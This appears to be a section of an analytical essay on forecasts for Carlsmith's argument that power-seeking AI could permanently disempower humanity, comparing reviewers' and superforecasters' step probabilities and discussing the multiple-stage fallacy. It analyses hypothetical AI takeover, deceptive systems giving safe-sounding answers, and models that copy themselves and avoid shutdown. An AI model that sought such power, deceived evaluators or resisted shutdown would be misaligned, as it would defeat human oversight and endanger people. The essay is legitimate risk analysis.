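Ben Levinstein gave 50% and wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI. Even a large majority of safe systems would not be enough if one rogue system could release a pathogen that a hundred safe ones couldn't contain. In an online discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a paper arguing that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, one participant observed that every later system must also be safe unless the existing ones can stop it. Eli Lifland's 80% fits with his argument in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the world needs to reach a lasting safe state, not just survive the latest failure.

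Levinstein also thought humans might have advantages other than intelligence, and that AI systems might gain power because people gave it to them. A voluntary transfer is hard to classify in Carlsmith's model. If people gave up power knowingly and the systems hadn't sought it, Disempowerment would be false, even if people later regretted the decision and couldn't reverse it. But if the systems had manipulated people into the transfer, it could count as misaligned power-seeking.

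Daniel Kokotajlo's 95% leaves humanity very little chance of recovering from a trillion-dollar failure. This is consistent with his doubts about how well civilisation responds to warnings, and with his expectation that APS systems will arrive early. He was still writing about the danger of a takeover when he and several colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In one of its two endings, AI systems kill nearly everyone. The scenario doesn't include a revised figure for this step, so his 95% should also be cited with its date.

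David Thorstad gave 0.5%. He later developed his doubts about the wider argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, where he separates three claims that people often conflate: (1) power would help many kinds of agent achieve their goals, (2) many kinds of agent will therefore seek power, and (3) they will seek so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose its own. The case for catastrophe needs the third claim, but Thorstad argues that it doesn't follow from the other two. Very few people want to rule the world. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

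Thorstad's argument is most useful against the earlier steps. The Disempowerment step assumes that some systems have already done enormous damage in pursuit of power, so they evidently lack some of the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing banks. Stealing billions is still very different from seeking permanent control of humanity. But in Carlsmith's website example, no system aims to disempower people. Each seeks enough power to get more clicks, and together they leave people with no power. Thorstad's distinction is therefore a good reason to doubt that a single system would take over, but a weaker reason to doubt that many systems could do so together.

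He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research into a cure for cancer, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal is evidence that a language model can recognise a terrible plan, but a deceptive system could give the same answer.

### Is 5% too low?

The superforecasters' 5% means that people would avoid permanent disempowerment in nineteen out of twenty worlds that had reached this step. In all of those worlds, safe APS systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, people have deployed dangerous ones anyway, and these have caused more than a trillion dollars of damage. The governments and companies that failed to prevent the damage would usually have to manage the recovery. Someone who thinks about how well present-day institutions might cope with a rogue AI is likely to underestimate the probability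 of permanent disempowerment at this step, because many of the worlds in which institutions cope well never reach it.

A low figure can still make sense, because the damage could take very different forms. Suppose that in some of these worlds the trillion dollars of damage comes from separate failures that people can stop one at a time, and only 2% of those worlds end in disempowerment. In the rest, people are already struggling to remove systems that have spread widely, and half end in disempowerment. With these invented rates, a forecaster who gives 5% must think that about 6% of the worlds are of the harder kind, while Carlsmith's 40% would require about 79%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which kind of damage the forecaster imagines.

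The best argument for the lower figure is that a disaster can make people do things they would never have considered before. Carlsmith, for example, could imagine research bans after a deadly attack by a rogue AI. Aschenbrenner gave Open Philanthropy the example of the enormous sacrifices other countries made to defeat the Nazis. He also thought modern societies were already far too cautious about new technology. Authorities had suspended the Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine during a pandemic over extremely rare side effects, and no country had run human challenge trials in 2020, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. He believed such trials could have brought vaccines forward by six months or more and given a country a huge competitive advantage.

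Carlsmith agreed that this caution was encouraging but cited gain-of-function research as a contrary example. The vaccine cases also required much less of governments, because a single regulator can suspend a vaccine. After an AI disaster, governments might have to shut down profitable systems in many countries at once, including some that their own armies and hospitals depended on, and the systems might resist.

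Extreme measures also work only if people can see what has gone wrong and still have the power to stop it. Both conditions held when the war against the Nazis began. They would probably hold after a sudden attack by a system that needed a few large data centres, so a forecaster who expects that kind of disaster can reasonably give a probability well below Carlsmith's 40%. They are less likely to hold if the systems are hidden or too useful to switch off. A forecaster who gives 5% needs to be confident that such cases will be rare among worlds where earlier precautions have failed. The superforecasters' record on short-term questions gives little reason for that much confidence.

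### Would losing power be a catastrophe?

The last step, Catastrophe, concerns how good the future would be if humanity permanently and unintentionally lost power. Carlsmith put the probability that this would be a catastrophe at 95%, though he said he hadn't thought about it very much. The judgment depends partly on what the AI systems would do and partly on what makes a future good.

Suppose two forecasters agree on a 60% chance that the systems would create a future with almost nothing of value in it, and a 40% chance that they would create a flourishing civilisation of conscious AI systems, with humans in a minor role. A forecaster who considers that civilisation as good as anything humans would have built should give Catastrophe a probability of 60%. One who thinks that losing human control would itself destroy most of the future's value should give it nearly 100%. Both make the same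 predictions about what will happen, so nobody can tell from their forecasting records which of them is right.

Carlsmith rejects one reason for optimism, the idea that all sufficiently intelligent systems would discover the right values and act on them. If someone programs a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty instead. He is less sure about whether intelligent agents would learn to cooperate for strategic reasons, but he thinks people would be unwise to depend on this when AI systems are much more powerful than humans.

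Aschenbrenner gave 50%, for two reasons. He thought people would fight hard against a system with terrible objectives and probably win, so the systems that did take over would tend to be only slightly misaligned, such as one that maximised GDP and neglected opera. He compared the most likely result to a takeover by a political party one dislikes. He also thought AI systems might have better values than people. Evolution is a crude process but produced human morality, so he saw no reason to assume that training an AI would do worse.

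Carlsmith doubted that a world run to maximise GDP would stay pleasant, because GDP might stop tracking human welfare if a powerful system pushed it to extremes. He also did not expect a system trained to maximise clicks to develop anything like human morality. Another problem with the idea of slight misalignment is that catastrophe is conditional on High-Impact Failures, so misaligned systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage in these worlds. The systems that take over might not be the ones that did the damage, but it is odd to imagine people being relaxed about giving up power after that.

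Aschenbrenner also told Open Philanthropy that his views didn't fit neatly into the last two steps. His 20% for Disempowerment mostly left out takeovers by slightly misaligned systems, and he said he would have given Catastrophe less than 50% if he had included them. The product of his two figures, 10%, is therefore a better guide to his opinion than either figure alone. Carlsmith's product for the same two steps is 38%.

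Christian Tarsney gave Catastrophe a probability of 80%, partly because he found it plausible that people in these scenarios ought to have given the AI systems power but had refused. Carlsmith agrees that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, especially if the systems are conscious and have justified claims to political rights. He objects to people losing power by accident, before they understand what is at stake. A forecaster could share this objection and still think the resulting future might turn out well.

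Some philosophers would go further and deny that a future without humans must be a catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* lists several grounds for this, such as the view that creating people with good lives doesn't make the world better, and the possibility that our successors would be wiser and more numerous than us. Thorstad doesn't defend these positions in the paper, and as a reviewer he gave Catastrophe a probability of 98%.

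Carlsmith's reluctance to defer to the superforecasters' 40% is reasonable, since skill at predicting elections or wars doesn't make someone an authority on which futures are worth having. The panel may know more than he does about how such systems would behave, but the 40% also depends on that value judgement. Readers can substitute their own estimate for the 40% and keep the panel's other medians. Using Carlsmith's 95% raises the product of the panel's six medians from about 0.2% to 0.5%.

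## How authors, reviewers and superforecasters weighted social and technical steps

Multiplying the probabilities of the technical steps and those of the social steps separately roughly shows whether a forecaster's low overall probability comes from doubts about the technology or from expecting people to handle it well.

### Sorting the steps

The technical product combines Timelines and Alignment Difficulty, and the social product combines High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment. Both products at first exclude Incentives, which is partly technical and partly social, and Catastrophe, which is largely a value judgement.

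The steps don't divide neatly into social and technical. Alignment Difficulty depends partly on what buyers and regulators will accept, and estimates for the social steps depend partly on technical beliefs. Someone with great faith in governments could still give Disempowerment a high probability if they expected AI to go from manageable to overwhelming in a few weeks. Someone who distrusts governments could give it a low probability because they think it would be physically hard for machines to take over, so a low product of the social probabilities doesn't always indicate trust in institutions.

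The forecasters did not publish the products below, which are calculated here from their published answers. All figures are percentages. In the last column, Incentives counts as a social step.

| Forecaster | Technical product | Social product | Social product including Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (April 2021) | 26 | 26 | 21 |
| Aschenbrenner | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Garfinkel | 4.5 | 15 | 12 |
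| Kokotajlo | 58 | 86 | 77 |
| Levinstein | 49 | 40 | 26 |
| Lifland | 49 | 72 | 65 |
| Nanda | 46 | 40 | 20 |
| Tarsney | 28 | 20 | 16 |
| Thorstad | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Wallace | 3 | 71 | 57 |
| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 72 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Superforecasters (medians, May 2023) | 46 | 1.25 | 1.1 |

Soares isn't in the table because he didn't use all six steps, but his two technical figures multiply to 81%. The anonymous computer scientist gave no figure for Alignment Difficulty, but their figures for the social steps multiply to well below 1%.

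The superforecasters' probabilities for the technical steps are not unusual. Their product is almost the same as Nanda's, yet his total is 9% and theirs is 1%. For the social steps, every reviewer in the table except Thorstad has a product at least seven times the panel's. The technical steps divide the panel's overall probability by about 2 and the social steps by 80. For Wallace, the technical steps divide it by 33 and the social steps by 1.4.

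The ten reviewers in the table are split; six have a lower technical product and four have a lower social one. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who have the highest totals in the table, are both more confident that people would mishandle a hard safety problem than that the problem will be hard.

Counting Incentives as a social step changes little. Thorstad is the only reviewer who switches from a lower technical product to a lower social one. Carlsmith's two products were equal, but his social product is now slightly lower than his technical one. Aschenbrenner's two products become almost equal.

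Moving Alignment Difficulty to the social side matters more, at least for Garfinkel. His technical product would then be 30% and his social product about 2%, which would suggest that he trusts institutions. The original sorting describes him better, because his reasons for doubting that step were mostly about engineering. Wallace's technical product would still be lower than his social product, at 10% against 21%.

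### Swapping one person's figures for another's

Another way to find the source of a low total is to replace some of a forecaster's figures with Carlsmith's and see how much the total changes. The table shows the results, in percentages, for everyone whose steps multiply to less than Carlsmith's 5%. Wallace's figures leave out the Catastrophe step because he gave no probability for it.

| Forecaster | Product of own figures | With Carlsmith's technical figures | With Carlsmith's social figures |
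|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (medians) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 2.3 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| Tarsney | 3.5 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Garfinkel | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Wallace | 1.7 | 15 | 0.6 |
| Thorstad | 0.00002 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

The superforecasters' total depends mostly on the two social steps, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment. With Carlsmith's figures for those steps, it rises from 0.2% to 4.3%, and with his 95% for Catastrophe as well, it reaches about 10%, twice his own 2021 estimate. Carlsmith's total falls from 5% to about 0.25% if he adopts the superforecasters' medians for the two social steps and changes nothing else.

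The software engineer's total is also low mainly because of the social steps, almost entirely the 10% for High-Impact Failures. Wallace's and Garfinkel's totals are low because they doubt the technical steps. Aschenbrenner gives lower probabilities than Carlsmith for the social steps, the technical steps and Catastrophe, so substituting Carlsmith's figures for only one of these doesn't bring his total close to 5%. Tarsney differs only modestly from Carlsmith on each step. Thorstad gives extremely low probabilities for both the social and technical steps, and either set alone would keep his total very small.

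These swaps leave the other estimates unchanged, although a superforecaster who came to expect a trillion-dollar failure might also change their mind about how hard alignment is. The results show which estimates make a total low, but not why the forecaster chose them. To take invented figures, the panel's 5% for Disempowerment could combine a 25% chance that the systems are capable of taking over with a 20% chance that people would fail to stop them if they were. Someone with those beliefs would have much less faith in institutions than the 5% suggests.

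### What sceptical forecasters expect from institutions

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute investigated the reasons behind such numbers through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI and were mostly safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well.

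The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing on an online forum, and they had regular one-on-one video calls with someone from the other side. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They looked for "cruxes", questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change people's minds about the risk by 2100.

The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's because the study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It excluded a world in which people survived comfortably but had permanently lost power.

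Some of the small change in forecasts came from beliefs about society. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the response of policymakers and the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention. One participant went from 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation, which had hardly featured in their original model. Another went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention had made a slowdown seem more likely. Three people are a small sample, but their answers show that even someone very worried about the technology may have given little thought to the social steps.

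The sceptics tended to argue that society would respond well if AI showed early signs of harming people. One sceptic thought AI experts underestimated how many safeguards there would be and how much an imperfect safeguard can help. The sceptics' median probability that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely was 20.4%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. High costs and coordinated decisions both counted as reasons for not deploying it, so the 20.4% only partly reflects confidence in human restraint.

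On some questions the sceptics predicted much less regulation than the concerned group, though one might have expected them to predict more. They gave a 10% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the concerned group gave 80%. Neither group thought an enforced international pause of at least six months was likely (3% and 5%). On another question about AI regulation, the sceptics were more optimistic, at 50% against 36%.

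The sceptics also expected fewer warnings. They gave a 1% chance that evaluators would find, by 2030, that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, while the concerned group gave 25%. Someone who expects little danger soon has no reason to predict emergency laws, even if they believe governments would pass them when needed. The sceptics' confidence in society was mostly about how it would respond if real harm appeared, which the High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment steps cover.

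This question about evaluators brought the two sides closer than any other, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Participants also disagreed about what a positive result would imply about society. One sceptic thought it would lead people to strengthen their safeguards. A concerned participant thought it would show that evaluators were doing their job well, and another expected a better policy response but less time to carry it out.

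The researchers also asked about a worse kind of warning, two incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if this happened. The concerned group was inconsistent about whether the incidents would raise or lower the risk. Its median without them was 23% in both ten-minute forecasts and forecasts that took about an hour, but its median with them was 37% in the ten-minute forecasts and 17% in the longer ones. A disaster is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it may also frighten people into acting, and the concerned participants don't seem to have settled on which effect matters more.

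Technical progress and political action both mattered much more to the concerned group than to the sceptics. The concerned group's median would fall to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution in principle, and to 9% if a six-month pause were enforced. The sceptics' median would barely change in either case. A world with an international pause would also differ from ours in many other ways, so the 9% figure doesn't show how much the pause itself would reduce the risk.

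### Slow change or trust in society?

Trust in institutions only partly explains the sceptics' low estimates. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute names four main sources of disagreement: how well society will respond, when AI will far exceed human abilities in every relevant area, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, and whether killing everyone would still be difficult for a very advanced system.

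Both groups thought that powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, would probably arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics pointed to a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Others expected robots to improve more slowly than software.

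Carlsmith's model covers only the years to 2070, so a superforecaster who expects machines to take centuries to gain control can give Disempowerment 5% without assuming that governments or anyone else will respond well. The Good Judgment panel was a different exercise, and its members may have reasoned differently. But its figures fit the same pattern, with high confidence that the technology will be feasible and low probabilities for the steps in which it overpowers people.

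The groups' views were much closer over a longer period. The researchers asked about a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being. The sceptics' median probability of at least one such outcome in the next thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. The concerned group assigned 35 of its 40 percentage points to the years before 2100, whereas the sceptics assigned about 8 of their 30 to that period and most of the rest to the years after 2200. Even if the sceptics believe society will cope with AI this century, they don't seem to believe it always will. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), based on an interview with Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the project, also highlights the sceptics' concern about the next thousand years.

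### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The collaboration followed a larger project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. They worked in teams and had incentives to forecast accurately and to make arguments that persuaded others.

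The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much.

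In a later survey of the participants, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. Doubt about whether AGI would exist was therefore not the main reason for their low estimates. Similarly, the Good Judgment panel gave Timelines 80% but Disempowerment 5%.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved by mid-2025, and superforecasters and experts had performed about equally well overall. But both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On four measures of it, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened and experts 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.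 The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

This counts against the superforecasters, but its direct effect on the six-step total is small. The Good Judgment panel gives Timelines 80%, and raising that to 100% would increase the product of its medians only from 0.21% to 0.26%. The mistake matters more if faster progress also leaves people less time to correct failures, because the panel's social figures would then be too low as well. The resolved questions don't test this, since they covered subjects such as AI benchmarks, bioweapons, carbon capture and renewable energy, not how companies or governments would respond to dangerous AI.

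The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk. The superforecasters' good records and the experts' better record on AI benchmarks are therefore equally weak evidence about whether the risk of catastrophe is low, as the superforecasters estimated, or high, as the experts did.

### Was there enough argument?

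Carlsmith compared himself to the tournament's experts, who still disagreed with superforecasters after arguing with them. In a comment on his 2023 post about the Good Judgment results, a tournament participant objected that their group had barely argued. The participant thought that most superforecasters had not engaged with the case for AI risk in any depth, and that the estimates had taken much less effort than readers assumed.

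Others had similar complaints. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, said team activity seemed to fall off as the tournament went on.

These complaints are a good reason not to treat the tournament as a thorough hearing of the arguments. They explain less of the overall disagreement, because the adversarial collaboration fixed many of the problems and the two sides still didn't converge. Each side could also fairly summarise the other's case, although one reader of the Institute's results noticed that the sceptics' summary left out an important point, the concerned group's first argument that survival would require many things to go right.

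The way the researchers chose participants may help explain why the two groups in the collaboration did not converge. They chose sceptics who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament, and looked for concerned participants who would probably put it above 10%. People with such firm views may be harder to persuade than a random group. Because of this selection, the two medians also don't measure how common either opinion is among experts or forecasters in general.

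### How far to defer

One commenter on the Institute's summary suggested that the case for concern relies on long theoretical arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, which naturally takes several steps. Sceptics can instead rely on the fact that AI has never caused a disaster of this kind.

Another reader thought this was probably right but still argued for deferring to the forecasters. The reader said that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for their length. If one fails to persuade intelligent people with a good record of prediction, that is strong evidence that it isn't an exception. The reader added that people who work on AI risk have a personal stake in believing that their work may save the world, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1%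 to 2%.

Karger and colleagues offer some support for this suspicion. In the tournament, people with strong beliefs about AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people would be. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions too distant for anyone to check. This could also apply to sceptics, some of whom started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly.

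The forecasters' record also has limits. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence of skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one competition where superforecasters did well, the average question was open for 214 days. Nobody has a comparable record for events fifty years away. Not all skilled forecasters give low estimates of AI risk, either. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, published much higher ones in September 2022.

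Carlsmith accepted that he should give the panel's answer some weight. He reasoned that if hearing that the superforecasters agreed with him would have made him more confident, hearing that they disagreed had to make him less confident. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, expects with 70% confidence that a panel will give a lower figure, and would move to 16% if it gave a higher one. They must then move to about 7.4% if it gives a lower figure, because their two possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 10%. If they had been 90% sure of the lower figure, they would need to move only to about 9.3%.

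Carlsmith thought he would have expected the superforecasters to give lower estimates than his, though he hadn't written down a forecast beforehand. He also gave some weight to the views of investors and academic economists, who didn't seem to expect the explosive growth that very advanced AI might bring. All this made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning, but because he had expected much of it, it was consistent for him to change his view only slightly.

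The tournament gives some reason to prefer AI experts' forecasts of the pace of technical progress. They have no obvious advantage on the social steps, where people who regularly forecast what governments and companies will do may have useful experience. The panel's 25% for High-Impact Failures therefore deserves more weight than its answer on Catastrophe, which is mostly a question of values. Its 5% for Disempowerment is harder to trust because nobody has practice forecasting recovery from such a failure.

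Someone who defers substantially to the panel on the social steps can still reach a total far above the panel's. Averaging Carlsmith's combined probability for those steps, 26%, with the panel's 1.25% gives about 14%. Multiplying that by the panel's medians for the other four steps gives a total of about 2.3%, eleven times the product of the panel's own figures.

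## Whether multiplying the steps gives a trustworthy total

The total is only as trustworthy as the conditional probabilities multiplied to get it. Critics of multi-step models think people tend to underestimate these probabilities, which makes the total too low.

Their standard example is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. He listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president and gave him a 50% chance at each, which made the total about 2%. By March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 74%. Silver's figures implied 25%, since two stages remained at 50% each. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the case in 2016 to illustrate the multiple-stage fallacy.

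Silver's low forecast for Trump may have been reasonable, because Trump's success surprised many people. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article on the Alignment Forum, argues that the mistake was more likely in the later stages. Silver's figures gave Trump no better than an even chance at each of the next two stages even if he had already won the first four. But four wins would have shown that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought.

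Yudkowsky describes three errors that can make such a total too low. When estimating a later step, people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. They may avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so every extra step lowers the product. And they may overlook ways of reaching the outcome that skip a step. He adds that a sceptic who wants a low number will be tempted to list more steps.

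Others doubted that the method was a fallacy. Yudkowsky's "egregious" example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he knew of no other route nearly as likely as the one he had broken down. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he treated Yudkowsky's account as describing one way to get a prediction wrong. In the same discussion, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first superforecasters, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. But those forecasters got quick feedback on their answers, which nobody gets on AI catastrophes.

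People may also make the opposite mistake. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, connects Yudkowsky's argument with an alleged tendency not to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events, which would make the total too high.

### A shared cause behind the social steps

Failing to condition on earlier steps causes the largest error when the steps share a cause. For High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment, an obvious shared cause is the competence of institutions. Governments and companies that are bad at preventing a trillion-dollar failure will probably also be bad at recovering from one.

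Suppose that institutions are competent in half of all possible worlds and incompetent in the other half, with these invented probabilities:

| | Competent institutions | Incompetent institutions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large failure | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| No recovery, if there is a large failure | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Large failure and no recovery | 3% | 72% | 37.5% |

A forecaster who multiplies the two averages gets 0.60 × 0.45, or 27%. The correct figure is 37.5%. Out of 100 worlds, 60 have a large failure, and 45 of those have incompetent institutions. The chance of no recovery after a failure is therefore

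(15/60) × 10% + (45/60) × 80% = 62.5%

and 0.60 × 0.625 gives 37.5%. The 45% is the average over all the worlds, but the second step applies only to those in which the first has already come true.

The example isn't specific to AI, but the technical steps seem less exposed to this error. Carlsmith told Soares that the absolute difficulty of alignment seems largely unrelated to when APS systems become feasible or how well civilisation responds to the problem. Bad government doesn't make the engineering harder, though it may mean less of it gets done.

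Some causes affect both kinds of step. If AI capabilities jump suddenly, researchers have less time to solve alignment and governments have less time to correct failures. Carlsmith's candidates for a hidden common cause include a fast or concentrated jump, general incompetence, and the possibility that Yudkowsky might be right about things in general. If Yudkowsky were right about one disputed step, that wouldn't cause the next to come true, but it would be a reason to trust him more about it. A forecaster's probabilities for two steps can therefore be linked even if the steps have no physical connection.

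A disaster may change institutions as well as reveal how good they are. Suppose a large failure frightens the incompetent governments into reform, so that their chance of not recovering falls from 80% to 50%. The correct conditional probability is then 40%, and the total is 24%. Multiplying the original averages would give 27%, which is only slightly too high because two errors partly offset each other. The calculation ignores the fact that a failure is evidence of incompetence, which lowers the result, but it also leaves out the reform that a failure may prompt, which raises it.

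Carlsmith's remedy is to make a common cause a separate step. In the Trump case, a forecaster could ask how likely it was that Trump was a really effective campaigner, and then how likely he was to win if so. The forecaster would also have to add the chance that he won without being one. In the example above, counting only the worlds with incompetent institutions gives 36% and leaves out the 1.5% from failures in competent ones.

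Carlsmith's six steps contain no such premise, so his conditional probabilities must account for the whole effect. He told Soares that he had been thinking about revising his figure for Disempowerment to reflect a stronger correlation with trillion-dollar damage. Raising it from 40% to 60%, with the other figures unchanged, would increase his 2021 total from 5.1% to 7.7%.

Carlsmith also ran a simulation that drew each probability at random from a range between his low and high estimates. This gave a somewhat narrower range of totals than setting every step to its lowest or highest value. But he warned that the sampling missed some correlations. If a simulation draws the probabilities separately, it will often pair a pessimistic value for one step with an optimistic value for another, even when both depend on the same beliefs about institutions. The resulting range of totals may therefore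 be too narrow.

### Reluctance to give extreme probabilities

If a forecaster tries to look reasonably uncertain by giving every step about 50%, the number of steps largely determines the answer. Six steps give about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of these two figures. He worried that the estimate was mostly a product of the format.

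The match is suggestive but doesn't prove much. Carlsmith's answers ranged from 40% to 95%, and he gave reasons for each, but many other sets of beliefs would also produce a number between 1.6% and 12.5%.

Soares's own answers are a more direct test. For a three-step version of the argument he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that the six-step version would give him a lower total, and it did. His quick estimates of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% multiply to 69%. He concluded that he had not fully escaped the fallacy, and thought his probabilities would rise if he reflected further. These are one person's rough answers, so they can't show how large the effect usually is.

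Slightly lowering each estimate greatly reduces the total for someone who thinks every step is very likely. Six steps at 95% give a total of 74%, but six at 85% give 38%. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially at risk of lowering their estimates this way. The market price implied roughly 90% and 80% for Trump's last two stages, which would have sounded rash to anyone who couldn't see the market.

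Avoiding extremes can also make a total too high. Someone who thinks a step has a 1% chance but writes 5% makes the product five times as large. If the superforecasters were reluctant to give extreme answers, their real estimate for Disempowerment might be lower than the 5% they gave. The complaint is stronger against a low total from someone who is nearly sure of each step than against one from someone who strongly doubts a particular step.

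Soares had another reason for expecting high probabilities late in the chain. The future usually surprises people, so if someone names the stages in advance and the first two happen, that person probably understood something about how events would unfold, and the remaining stages deserve more confidence. Carlsmith agreed. His report includes a related doubt, that the whole argument feels like "a very specific way things could go" and that such detailed visions usually turn out wrong. That doubt should lower the probabilities of the early steps most. Once AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, the vision has already proved substantially right, so a forecaster shouldn't lower the probability of Disempowerment for the same reason again.

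### Does survival need many things to go right?

Carlsmith also wrote his argument in a positive form, to counter the feeling that doubting a claim is more respectable than accepting it. This version lists things that might save humanity, such as APS systems not being feasible by 2070 or alignment not being especially hard. Any one of them would be enough. He arrived at a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

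Soares thought that this didn't solve the problem, because catastrophe still required six things to happen and survival only one. A forecaster who gave about 50% to each of six possible ways to survive would conclude that survival was 98% likely, merely because there were so many. He suggested an alternative argument in which survival depended on several conditions all being met. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that handled alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to sound uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, for a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that these weren't his own numbers.

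A person who accepted that 22.5% along with Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe would have more than 70% of the probability left over, so at least one of the products must omit much of what it is supposed to measure. Soares thought forecasters should work through both arguments and find where they conflict.

Carlsmith found this helpful, but replied that the answer depends mostly on whether humanity really needs all three things. It might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy alignment problem. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and 50% likely otherwise, the total chance of survival is about 61%. For the total to reach 95%, survival would have to be about 94% likely when at least one condition fails. Humanity also needs neither easy alignment nor a good research culture to survive until 2070 if nobody can build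 APS systems by then, and Carlsmith had put the chance of that at 35%.

Carlsmith also replied more generally that some claims really do require many things to happen, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Splitting that prediction into parts is legitimate. In his view, a good argument shows how many separate things have to happen, without inventing extra ones, and makes the links between them easy to see. Soares agreed that arguments differ in this way, but still thought that survival was the outcome with many requirements and that Carlsmith's numbers were far too low because he had treated survival as easy.

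*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many separate routes to an outcome has its own bias. If there are ten mutually exclusive routes, each with a 1% chance, the total is 10%. A forecaster who finds 1% uncomfortably extreme and gives each route 5% will get 50%. An argument for catastrophe that lists many routes therefore deserves the same suspicion as an argument against it that lists many steps.

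Lifland also objected to the structure, because he wanted forecasters to ask how humanity might reach lasting safety, not just how it might avoid catastrophe. He compared this to a strategy board game, in which good players look for positions from which they will probably win, even if the game is far from over. The equivalent for AI might be a world in which the main developers have agreed to slow down, use safer AI to police dangerous systems, and do a lot of alignment research.

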